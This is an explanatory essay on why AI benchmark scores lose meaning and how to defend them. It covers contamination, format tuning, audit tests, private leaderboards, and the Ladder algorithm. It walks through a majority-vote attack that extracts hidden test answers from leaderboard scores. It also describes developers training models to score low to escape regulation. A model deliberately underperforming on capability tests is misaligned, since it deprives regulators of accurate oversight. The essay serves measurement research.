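# Keeping AI indicators informative: private tests, rotation, independent measurement and signals that are costly to fake

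## Why do AI indicators lose information once decisions depend on them?

An AI indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge how capable AI systems are, or how fast they improve. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and divided each into the phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns the answers into a number. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so the score is useful only to the extent that it gives evidence about the reasoning. The paper calls this property construct validity, a term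 borrowed from psychological testing.

A language model learns from training data, a body of text and code that can run to trillions of words. Developers then measure the model on a test set, which is made up of questions that should be absent from the training data. Solving an unfamiliar problem shows some ability that should carry over to other new problems, but a model that saw the problem in training may only be recalling the solution. A test set is also a small sample of all possible questions, and a good score on it indicates how the model would do on the rest only if nothing sets the sampled questions apart from them.

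### Who acts on the scores

The European Union has written benchmarks into law. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk", which brings extra obligations, if it has high-impact capabilities as judged by technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but Recital 111 treats computation as only an approximation of capability and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested running a model on a basket of benchmarks, adding up the weighted scores, and comparing the total with that of a reference model. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards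 and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. Such a figure is easy to use in arguments about export controls.

Investors also watch benchmark results. The broadcaster DW described Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the latest to rock financial markets. According to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when it listed on the stock market. Many things move a share price, and nobody can say how much of that rise came from test results. But a valuation so far above revenue depends on beliefs about future capability, and benchmark scores are among the few numbers investors can base those beliefs on.

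Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, and so do AI developers. OpenAI writes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it tracks and forecasts progress in software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that evaluation results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions.

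All this gives developers a reason to care about the score itself. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to reach top scores on evaluations such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The general problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later paraphrase: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The paraphrase leaves out the mechanism and the size of the effect, and it can lead people to blame every uninformative benchmark on somebody trying to raise their score.

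### Four ways a score loses meaning

The most familiar problem is contamination, where test questions, answers or close copies are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise everything, but they will do better than students who saw nothing. Contamination is often unintentional, because developers train on enormous crawls of the web, where public test sets are posted. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. The auditors masked answers, and GPT-4 could supply them in 57% of cases, well above chance. The remedy is to keep the questions out of the training data by hiding them or writing new ones.

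A developer can tune a model to a test's format without any leaked questions. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed demand a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. They also point to AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model trained on thousands of AIME-like problems may score very well and still make mistakes with larger numbers. A little practice with the format makes a score more accurate, because a model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong place scores below its ability. Beyond that, practice raises the score without improving the ability. Keeping the questions secret does little to prevent this, since the developer needs to know only what they look like. An audit test, which measures the same ability in another form and has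 low stakes, does help.

Both of these are gaming, which here means any action, intentional or not, that changes an indicator without a matching change in what the indicator stands for. A developer who carelessly includes a test in the training data spoils the measurement as much as one who does it on purpose, though we would blame the second developer more.

Faulty test items can distort scores without any action by the developer. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended, are broken. Scores can be too low when an automatic check requires a detail missing from the instructions and rejects correct programs, or too high when a check tests too little and accepts incomplete ones. Faulty items need to be found and repaired, but restricting access to a test to prevent leaks leaves fewer people who can find its mistakes.

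The last way an indicator loses information is saturation through real mastery. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, also require the top scores to be close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow, and they found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied. They call it stagnation when the leading models have similar scores well below that level. Noise or a shared weakness can cause stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. If a valid test saturates because models have learned to do the task, Akhtar and colleagues note that the task can be considered solved. No one has cheated in this case, but a harder test is needed to tell the top models apart.

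Real benchmarks often have several of these problems at once, and choosing the wrong remedy can waste a lot of work. For example, a harder test drawn from the same public sources will leak as the old one did, and keeping a faulty test private won't correct its faults.

### How higher stakes muddle a score

*Muddled Information* (2019), by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, presents a model of gaming that is simple enough to work through by hand. People in the model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the observed result above that level. The paper applies the model to credit scores, school tests and web search, but it also fits AI developers fairly well. The natural action is then the score an AI model would earn if nobody tried to influence it, which can be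 called its true capability if the test is otherwise sound.

Suppose each extra point on a benchmark is worth s to a developer, where s stands for the stakes. Suppose also that pushing the score up by b points costs b²/(2g), where g is the developer's gaming ability. The first few points come cheap and later ones get steadily dearer. The developer pushes until the next point costs exactly what it is worth, which happens at b = s × g. So

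$$\text{score} = \text{capability} + s \times \text{gaming ability}.$$

This is the linear form that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, also use. Scores now differ between developers for two reasons, and if capability and gaming ability are independent, the two variances simply add. The share of the variance in scores that is due to capability is then

$$\frac{\text{Var(capability)}}{\text{Var(capability)} + s^2\,\text{Var(gaming ability)}}.$$

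If capability has a variance of 1 and gaming ability a variance of 0.25, capability accounts for 100% of the variance in scores when there are no stakes (s = 0), 80% at s = 1, 50% at s = 2 and 20% at s = 4, with gaming ability accounting for the rest. Capability's share falls slowly at first and then quickly because s is squared. Rankings can change too. If one developer has capability 1.0 and gaming ability 0.5, and a rival has 0.6 and 1.1, the first leads by 1.0 to 0.6 at s = 0 but trails by 1.5 to 1.7 at s = 1.

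Differences in gaming ability between developers distort the ranking. If all developers game equally well, every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays correct, and capability still accounts for 100% of the variance in scores, whatever the stakes. A customer choosing the best model loses nothing, but the higher scores can mislead a regulator who uses a fixed threshold and a forecaster, whose trend line will mix growing capability with growing stakes.

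The assumption of independence also matters, because large, rich developers may well be better both at building models and at raising scores. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 and the same variances as before, capability accounts for 89% of the variance at s = 1 and 75% at s = 2, compared with 80% and 50% under independence. The score still becomes a worse measure of capability as the stakes rise, but more slowly.

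A more serious challenge comes from data in *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The paper examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their school or as an entrance exam for leading universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes version, as the model would predict, which is consistent with richer students paying for test preparation. But the high-stakes scores were also more informative about how students later did at college, probably because whatever makes a student good at preparing for an exam also helps at university. Frankel and Kartik allow for this, since their conclusions can reverse when the person reading the score cares enough about the ability to game it.

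The Brazilian result probably offers little reassurance about AI benchmarks. A student takes study habits along to college, but skill at tuning a model to a test stays with the developer's staff, so customers who buy access to the model don't benefit from it. An investor might, since the same staff will build the next model. However, this argument rests only on how the two cases differ, not on a measurement like the Brazilian one.

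Frankel and Kartik also conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to putting less weight on the score than the data seem to justify. In their worked example, both variances are 1, and the stakes equal the weight that the decision-maker puts on the score. Taking scores at face value means a weight of 1. By their formula, the average squared error is then 1, even after correcting for the general inflation. This is the same error as ignoring the scores and treating everyone as average. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating and adjusting the weight ends up at about 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29.

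That last gain is modest, and nobody can obtain it for AI benchmarks because many investors, customers and agencies read the same scores. Any one of them that deliberately underuses the information puts itself at a disadvantage while barely changing what developers do. Each new user can also make the scores less informative for existing users, as Frankel and Kartik describe in *Muddled Information*. For example, when an investor starts trading on a benchmark that researchers have relied on for years, the stakes rise and the researchers get a worse measurement.

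### When a low score pays

Developers have so far had reason to want high scores, but the AI Act gives those who want to avoid the obligations that come with high-impact capabilities a reason to want low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss two ways a developer can lower a score. It can train the model to do worse on the relevant tests, or run the tests in a way that doesn't show everything the model can do. They expect concern for reputation to limit this, since customers take a low score as a sign of a weak product. They also propose that the regulator's result should take precedence if the regulator uses the developer's stated methods and gets substantially better results.

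In the formula, understatement makes s negative. Because s is squared in the share, understatement removes as much information from the score as inflation of the same strength. In practice, the market encourages developers to report high scores and regulation encourages them to report low ones. Which incentive is stronger depends on the developer's position. A leading laboratory far above the threshold gains nothing by understating its results a little, but a smaller one just above it might. Reputation deters understatement only as long as customers and regulators see the same number, so a developer can escape this deterrent by reporting one result to the authority and advertising another.

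People who build and use AI indicators have five main defences against gaming. Private test sets keep the questions from developers and the public, so that models cannot train on them. Rotation replaces some or all of the questions, either on a schedule or when they stop being informative, which limits how long a leaked answer stays useful. A portfolio combines several indicators, so that gaming one of them changes the overall result only slightly. Third-party measurement assigns the testing to an organisation that neither built the model nor gains from its score. Costly signals replace the test score with an action that takes much less money or effort for a developer with the claimed capability than for one without it.

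## How can an inflated score be told from real progress?

The most direct check is to write a new test of the same kind, give it to the same models and compare the scores. A model that has learned the old questions and little else will do worse on the new ones. But any model will do worse if the new questions are harder, so much of the work in studies that use this check goes into ruling that out.

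Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wrote the problem as a sum. Let A be a model's accuracy on a test, and P the accuracy it would have on the whole pool of questions that the test samples. Then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}).$$

A model's scores on the old and new tests can differ for three reasons. Developers may have fitted the model to the particular questions in the old test, deliberately or not. The two pools of questions may differ in difficulty. Chance also affects which questions end up in the new test, though this effect is small if the test is large. Fitting and difficulty cannot be separated with a single model. It might be possible with a long series of models, because the developers of later models have had more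 chances to fit them to the old test.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs, and by 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues collected new test images from the same sources, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counted as correct if any of the model's five best guesses was right, its drop equalled about five years of progress in the field.

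The ranking hardly moved. The top ImageNet model slipped to third, the fourth rose to first with practically the same score, and AlexNet, the network that had started the deep learning boom in 2012, stayed in 64th place. New accuracy followed old accuracy along a straight line,

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2,$$

so a model with 70% on the old images could expect 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% could expect 68.6%. The better model loses slightly less (11.4 points against 12.5). This is the main evidence that gaming did not cause the drop. If years of tuning against the same images had inflated the scores, the latest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.

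Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the usual ways of matching new test images to old ones introduce a statistical bias. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in ImageNet accuracy remained unexplained. So most of a drop that looked like a decade of overfitting came from how the new test set was built. This is a good reason to be suspicious of results from any new test set built to match an old one, unless someone has checked that the two are equally difficult.

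The ranking did eventually become less informative at the top, but for a different reason. Some of the original labels were wrong, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares scores under the original labels with scores under corrected ones, and reports a strong linear relationship for the weaker half of the models and a looser one among the best. Several of the best models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did.

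### A twin for GSM8K

Contamination is a concern with language models, though it hardly was with ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k to measure how much contamination had inflated scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Human annotators wrote the new problems without help from language models and were asked to match GSM8K in the number of solution steps. The team then selected 1,205 problems that matched GSM8K in the size of their answers.

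They then tested whether the new problems matched those in GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators, given 15 minutes, solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, which suggests that the new set is, if anything, slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

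The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k. Some sources, such as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues' *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), give a figure of 13% for a Mistral model, but 8% is the largest drop in the GSM1k paper. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost accuracy at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems.

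Uneven losses can disturb a ranking more than the nearly uniform losses on ImageNet did, but large differences between models remain. Mistral's models were still among the strongest open ones after their scores dropped, and Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

The leading models showed little or no gap, perhaps because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them before. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination. If they are right, a small gap is better evidence that the test has become easy than that the training data was clean.

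### Looking for traces of the test

Writing a new test to match the original is expensive, and it shows how much scores are inflated but not why. Other methods look for evidence that a model has already been exposed to the questions.

To check whether a score is inflated, developers most often search their training data for text that overlaps with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search in which developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that overlap in meaning. That is manageable for 1,535 tasks, but Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that decontamination (removing test material from training data) fails on a corpus of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read. Paraphrased test items get past a search for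 matching strings, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds that a model can also pick up a benchmark indirectly, from datasets derived from it. Outsiders can't run the search unless the developer shares the data.

A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can filter any document containing the code out of their training data, and anyone can later ask a model to complete the code. If the model succeeds, it has almost certainly trained on some document containing it. But filtering is voluntary, and the blog post *The benchmark leak* (2026), on tianpan.co, asserts without evidence that most data pipelines never look for canaries. The more basic weakness is that people quote questions in forums, or copy them into their own datasets, without the code, so a model can train on the whole test and still fail to complete the canary.

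Researchers can also probe a model for memorised answers by masking part of a question, as the auditors of MMLU did, or by measuring how much probability the model assigns to the exact text of the test. Using such probes, OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some SWE-bench solutions from memory. Zhang and colleagues compared the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test with how far its score fell on GSM1k, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. Math-Shepherd was one of the most overfitted models but assigned the test a fairly low probability, perhaps because its developers had used a second model to reward correct reasoning steps, and that model carried information about the solutions. The Llemma models assigned the test a high probability but showed almost no overfitting. Their public training data does contain some GSM8K problems, but too few to matter.

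Finally, one can compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data ends, as date-stamped coding tests do. A sharp fall at the cutoff suggests that the model remembered the older questions. However, the newer questions may just be harder. Memorization may also produce no fall if developers added recent data late in training or if the "new" questions rework old ones.

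A model that passes all these checks may still be contaminated. Suppose that half of all models are contaminated, and that a detector catches 40% of those and never accuses a clean one. Of 100 models, 80 will pass, and 30 of these will be contaminated. A pass lowers the probability of contamination only from 50% to 37.5%, so it is weak evidence that a model is clean. Some gaming also leaves no test questions in the training data to detect. For example, a developer can use a benchmark to shape a model by trying many versions on it and releasing the one with the highest score.

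### How large a dose it takes

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated small language models with test data. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. Most earlier experiments had used multiple-choice or classification tests, where a model only needs to prefer the right option.

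Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test problems scored near the level of clean models, while those trained on around 100 copies jumped to the ceiling. Rewording the problems or changing only the numbers brought every model back to the clean level, which was practically zero, showing that the contaminated models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics.

The test is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. Matching that share in a trillion-token corpus would take about 14,000 copies. Larger models memorise more easily, so the share may not be the right basis for comparison, but an accidental leak of a few copies is a much smaller exposure than the one that produced the jump.

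The effect of a leak also depends on the training that follows. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect, because the leaked copies became a smaller share of the training data. This may help to reconcile the results that *The Contamination Paradox* compares. Leaked tests raise scores in many experiments, but one group found little or no effect in models trained for as long as the leading developers train theirs. Additional training on MATH's official practice problems improved the models' fit to the test if they had seen fewer than 10 copies and worsened it if they had seen more, apparently because the additional training overwrote what they had memorised.

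Randomness in a model's output also disrupts memorised solutions. Models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by up to a factor of 40. Longer solutions were affected most, because one wrong token can make the model depart from the memorised text. A tester could use temperature as another check for contamination, although an uncontaminated model also gets worse at high temperature.

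Probes can detect exposure to a test even when it hasn't raised a model's score. Even a single copy of the test in the training data made its text more predictable to most models than any amount of clean training would have, according to the team's extrapolation, but did not change their scores. That fits the Llemma case, where the evidence of exposure was strong and the inflation negligible. The study's main limitation is that its models could not solve MATH problems at all without exposure to the test, so it can't show how a leak adds to real skill in a model thousands of times larger, which is what we would most like to know about the models on current leaderboards.

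### The district that changed its test

Schools faced the same problem decades earlier, and their records provide evidence of how long a new test stays informative, which the AI studies mostly lack. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The unnamed district published each school's results and treated them as important. It used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the study calls Test C, until the spring of 1986, and a similar one, Test B, from 1987.

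The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average in the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is one month of schooling. In mathematics, the typical school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C. Its score fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced Test C, a loss of about half a school year. Within three years, by 1990, it was back at 4.3, and the largest part of the recovery came between the first and second years of Test B.

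Some of that fall had causes other than score inflation. Pupils were unfamiliar with Test B, and its publisher had set the national average more recently, when it was higher. To find out whether pupils' mathematics had changed, the researchers gave the discarded Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools in 1990. The typical school scored 3.83, four months below the district's result on the same test in 1986. Adjusted for the newer averages, the score was 3.7, six months below the schools' Test B score that year. In one school the difference was more than three years.

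Lack of effort on a test with no consequences could not explain the gap on Test C. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions written to the same plan, and those pupils scored within a month of their official results. A further group took a test that covered the same mathematics but included open-ended questions. The researchers had used two other districts to adjust this test's scale for the harder format, but the pupils still scored seven months lower than on Test B.

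The study's most important result for AI may be that only tests of a different design revealed inflation. The parallel form, which had new questions of the same kind as Test B, showed none. Teachers had evidently prepared pupils for that kind of question, and the preparation worked equally well on the new ones. GSM1k is likewise a parallel form of GSM8K, so when a leading model does as well on both, we can conclude that it hasn't merely memorised GSM8K. An audit test of another design is needed to settle whether its score overstates its mathematical ability.

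In reading, the typical school fell from 3.8 to 3.0 when the test changed, and had regained only one month by 1990. On the old Test C it scored about 3.4, again four months below 1986, but results on the two tests differed little within 1990. The three-year recovery therefore applies to one subject, and I would not generalize from it, since preparation evidently raises scores faster on some tests than on others.

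*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the case for score inflation rests heavily on one unidentified district with unidentified tests. The objection is fair, since nobody can check the district's records or repeat the study there, and the researchers called their own results preliminary. But two larger-scale comparisons also support the case for inflation.

Robert Linn, Elizabeth Graue and Nancy Sanders published the earlier study in 1990. A physician, John Cannell, had pointed out that almost every state was reporting above-average results, a pattern that became known as the Lake Wobegon effect. Linn and his co-authors compared the gains of the late 1980s with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that schools have little reason to prepare for because its results have few consequences for them. NAEP showed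 less improvement than the state and district tests, and the gap was larger in mathematics than in reading.

The starkest example is Kentucky, which from 1992 rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on a state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the gains in a 1998 RAND report. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, a huge improvement for a whole state, while Kentucky's NAEP reading scores barely changed. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but about four times as much on the state's. An audit test is still useful when it shows some progress. Here it suggests that perhaps a quarter of the reported gain in mathematics was real, although the two tests did not cover exactly the same material.

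### Can rankings be trusted when scores cannot?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks that benchmarks have been more reliable than their critics allow, provided they are used to rank models. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that accuracies rarely carry over from one dataset to another but rankings often do. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset that has little in common with ImageNet except its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. If benchmarks work this way, we should not have expected the scores to hold up, and the drop that Recht and colleagues found matters less than the fact that the models kept their order.

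This argument is strong for the ImageNet era, when everyone trained on the same images. Competing models were about equally prepared for the test, which left their ranking intact. But developers of language models choose their own training data and seldom disclose it. Hardt accepts that this undermines his case, since a worse model may rank higher simply because it "crammed better for the test".

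*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much preparation for benchmarks affects scores. It compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe training practices that resemble such preparation. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems. The lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

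Leaked questions don't seem to be the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when they were scored on the probability they assigned to each answer. They had a large advantage when the same questions were presented as multiple choice, with lettered options as in MMLU. Since only the format changed, the newer models must have been better at the format. As in the school district, a fresh set of multiple-choice questions would not have revealed this.

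I find the GSM8K result harder to interpret. The extra training used some 600,000 mathematics problems, and a model may well learn mathematics from them. A customer who buys a model already trained this way gets something of value. But the result does show that the newer models led because of what they had trained on, not because they used computation better, so a forecaster who read their scores as a sign of more efficient training would have been badly misled.

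In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For models as released, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. After equal preparation, it was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only modestly before equal preparation, at 0.55, and reached 0.84 afterward.

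So rankings of language models can be made almost as stable as Hardt's argument requires, but only by someone who can train the models. The 2026 study covered models only up to 14 billion parameters because of the cost, and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models. The adjusted ranking also shows which model would be best after further training for a task, which isn't what many leaderboard readers want to know. It is useful to a company that plans to do that training, but less useful to a customer who will use the model as it is.

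## Do private test sets stop gaming?

The organisers of a private test keep the questions, or at least the answers, to themselves and return only a score. This blocks the most obvious kind of gaming, memorising the solutions. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an informal check of GPT-4 in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, using problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, but a private test would have given the model no old solutions to remember.

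Hiding the test file doesn't stop gaming if the answers are available elsewhere. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine learning competitions, disqualified the winning team in a $10,000 contest about pet adoption. The team had scraped the adoption website to get the private test data.

Developers can still practise the format of a secret test, as the school district's pupils did for Test B, and learn from their scores. Each score depends on the hidden answers, so it reveals a little about them. With enough scores, a developer can exploit that information without seeing a single question. This is called adaptive overfitting, in which developers repeatedly adjust their models in response to scores on the same test and end up with models that suit its questions better than other questions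 of the same kind.

### Scoring 60% without reading the questions

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only the scores a private test returns. For example, on a test with 1,000 yes/no questions, the attacker fills in 100 answer sheets at random, submits each one and notes its score. Most sheets score close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If a sheet scores below 50%, the attacker flips every answer on it, so that 49% becomes 51%. The average sheet is then about 1.26 points better than chance. Finally, the attacker answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sheets, which produces a sheet that scores about 60%.

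The vote works because it adds up many tiny advantages. On any one question, each adjusted sheet is right with a probability of about 0.5126, so right votes outnumber wrong ones by 2.5 on average. Luck moves that difference up or down by about 10 votes, which means the majority is often wrong, but it is right more often than a coin would be. For k sheets and n questions, the expected score is roughly

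$$\Phi\left(0.80\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. With 400 sheets the attacker reaches 69%, and with 1,000 sheets 79%. A longer test resists better: 100 sheets yield only 53% on a test of 10,000 questions. (Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the sheets that score below half instead of flipping them, which is a little less efficient and would reach about 57% in the first example.)

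The attacker has learned nothing useful, so the final answer sheet would score 50% on fresh questions. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to calculate the leaderboard score. The leaderboard score rose steadily, while results on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

Rounding the published scores offers little protection. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but the attack works even when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions. Limiting submissions is more effective because it directly reduces k, the number an attacker can make.

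An attacker learns nothing from submitting random answers to a test that asks for a working program or a written proof, because they would all score zero. But the attacker can take two real models and choose at random which one answers each question. By comparing the scores of many such mixtures, the attacker can gradually learn which model does better on which questions.

### Revealing less with each score

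Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, stops reporting small differences in score. The organiser records the developer's best score so far. When a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the developer sees the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is 3 points and the attacker's first random sheet scores 50%. A later sheet has to exceed 53% to change the reported score, and only about 3 in 100 random sheets will do so. The next has to exceed at least 56%, which fewer than one in 10,000 will do. So the attacker gets about two usable scores instead of 100, too few for a majority vote to help much. Submitting many more sheets doesn't help much either, because a score can't rise by 3 points more than about 33 times between 0 and 100%.

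Blum and Hardt proved that, with k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(k)/n. The attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to the square root of k/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the error the attack can cause on an ordinary leaderboard by ten, but raises the bound on the Ladder's error by about a quarter.

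A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so they also designed a version that sets its own. It compares two submissions question by question and reports a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error. They ran this version on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The only change in the top ten of the final ranking was that sixth and eighth place swapped. That contest had little overfitting, so the experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. The evidence that it stops dishonest ones comes from the simulated attack and the proof.

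The Ladder's main practical weakness is that one developer can pose as several. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each account, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead, so that extra accounts give no advantage. The Ladder also hides real progress. A developer whose new model is truly one point better may see no change in its score, which is frustrating when leading models differ by about that much.

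*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains a related method of the same name for general readers. An analyst can ask many kinds of question about the hidden data, but only through an algorithm that satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single data point has much influence on the answer. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding a little random noise. The analyst can then rely on the answers even when each new question depends on earlier ones. The protection eventually runs out, but the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of data points, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many. For leaderboards, Hardt recommends the Ladder as more accurate.

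Both methods were devised for competitions with a single score, but AI benchmarks often report several. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that reporting several scores considerably weakens the Ladder's protection. With one score, only a new overall record gives the developer any information. If the test reports separate scores for coding, mathematics and reading, a submission can be the best under some weighting of the three without being the best overall. As a result, many more submissions give the developer information.

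The experiment tested the attack using mixtures of two models and stored results from four collections of language-model benchmarks. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker built a final mixture by majority vote. This mixture beat all the genuine models on the questions used for feedback in 95% of trials with scores for each task and in 49% with a single score. It did not come first on the held-back questions in any trial.

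A minimum margin of improvement helps, as the theory predicts. On one of the four collections, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners to 8% with a single score, but only to 67% with scores for each task. Customers want to know whether a model is good at specific tasks such as coding, but publishing scores for each task makes the hidden test easier to exploit. However, an organiser does not have to accept 32,768 submissions from one developer, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

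### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can raise a score on a private test without combining any answers, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best result. If 27 versions are equally good and each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about two points too high on average, even though none of the versions has learned anything about the test. The excess is about 0.85 points with three versions and about 2.5 with 100. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead reflects a real difference, but readers can't tell how much from the published score alone.

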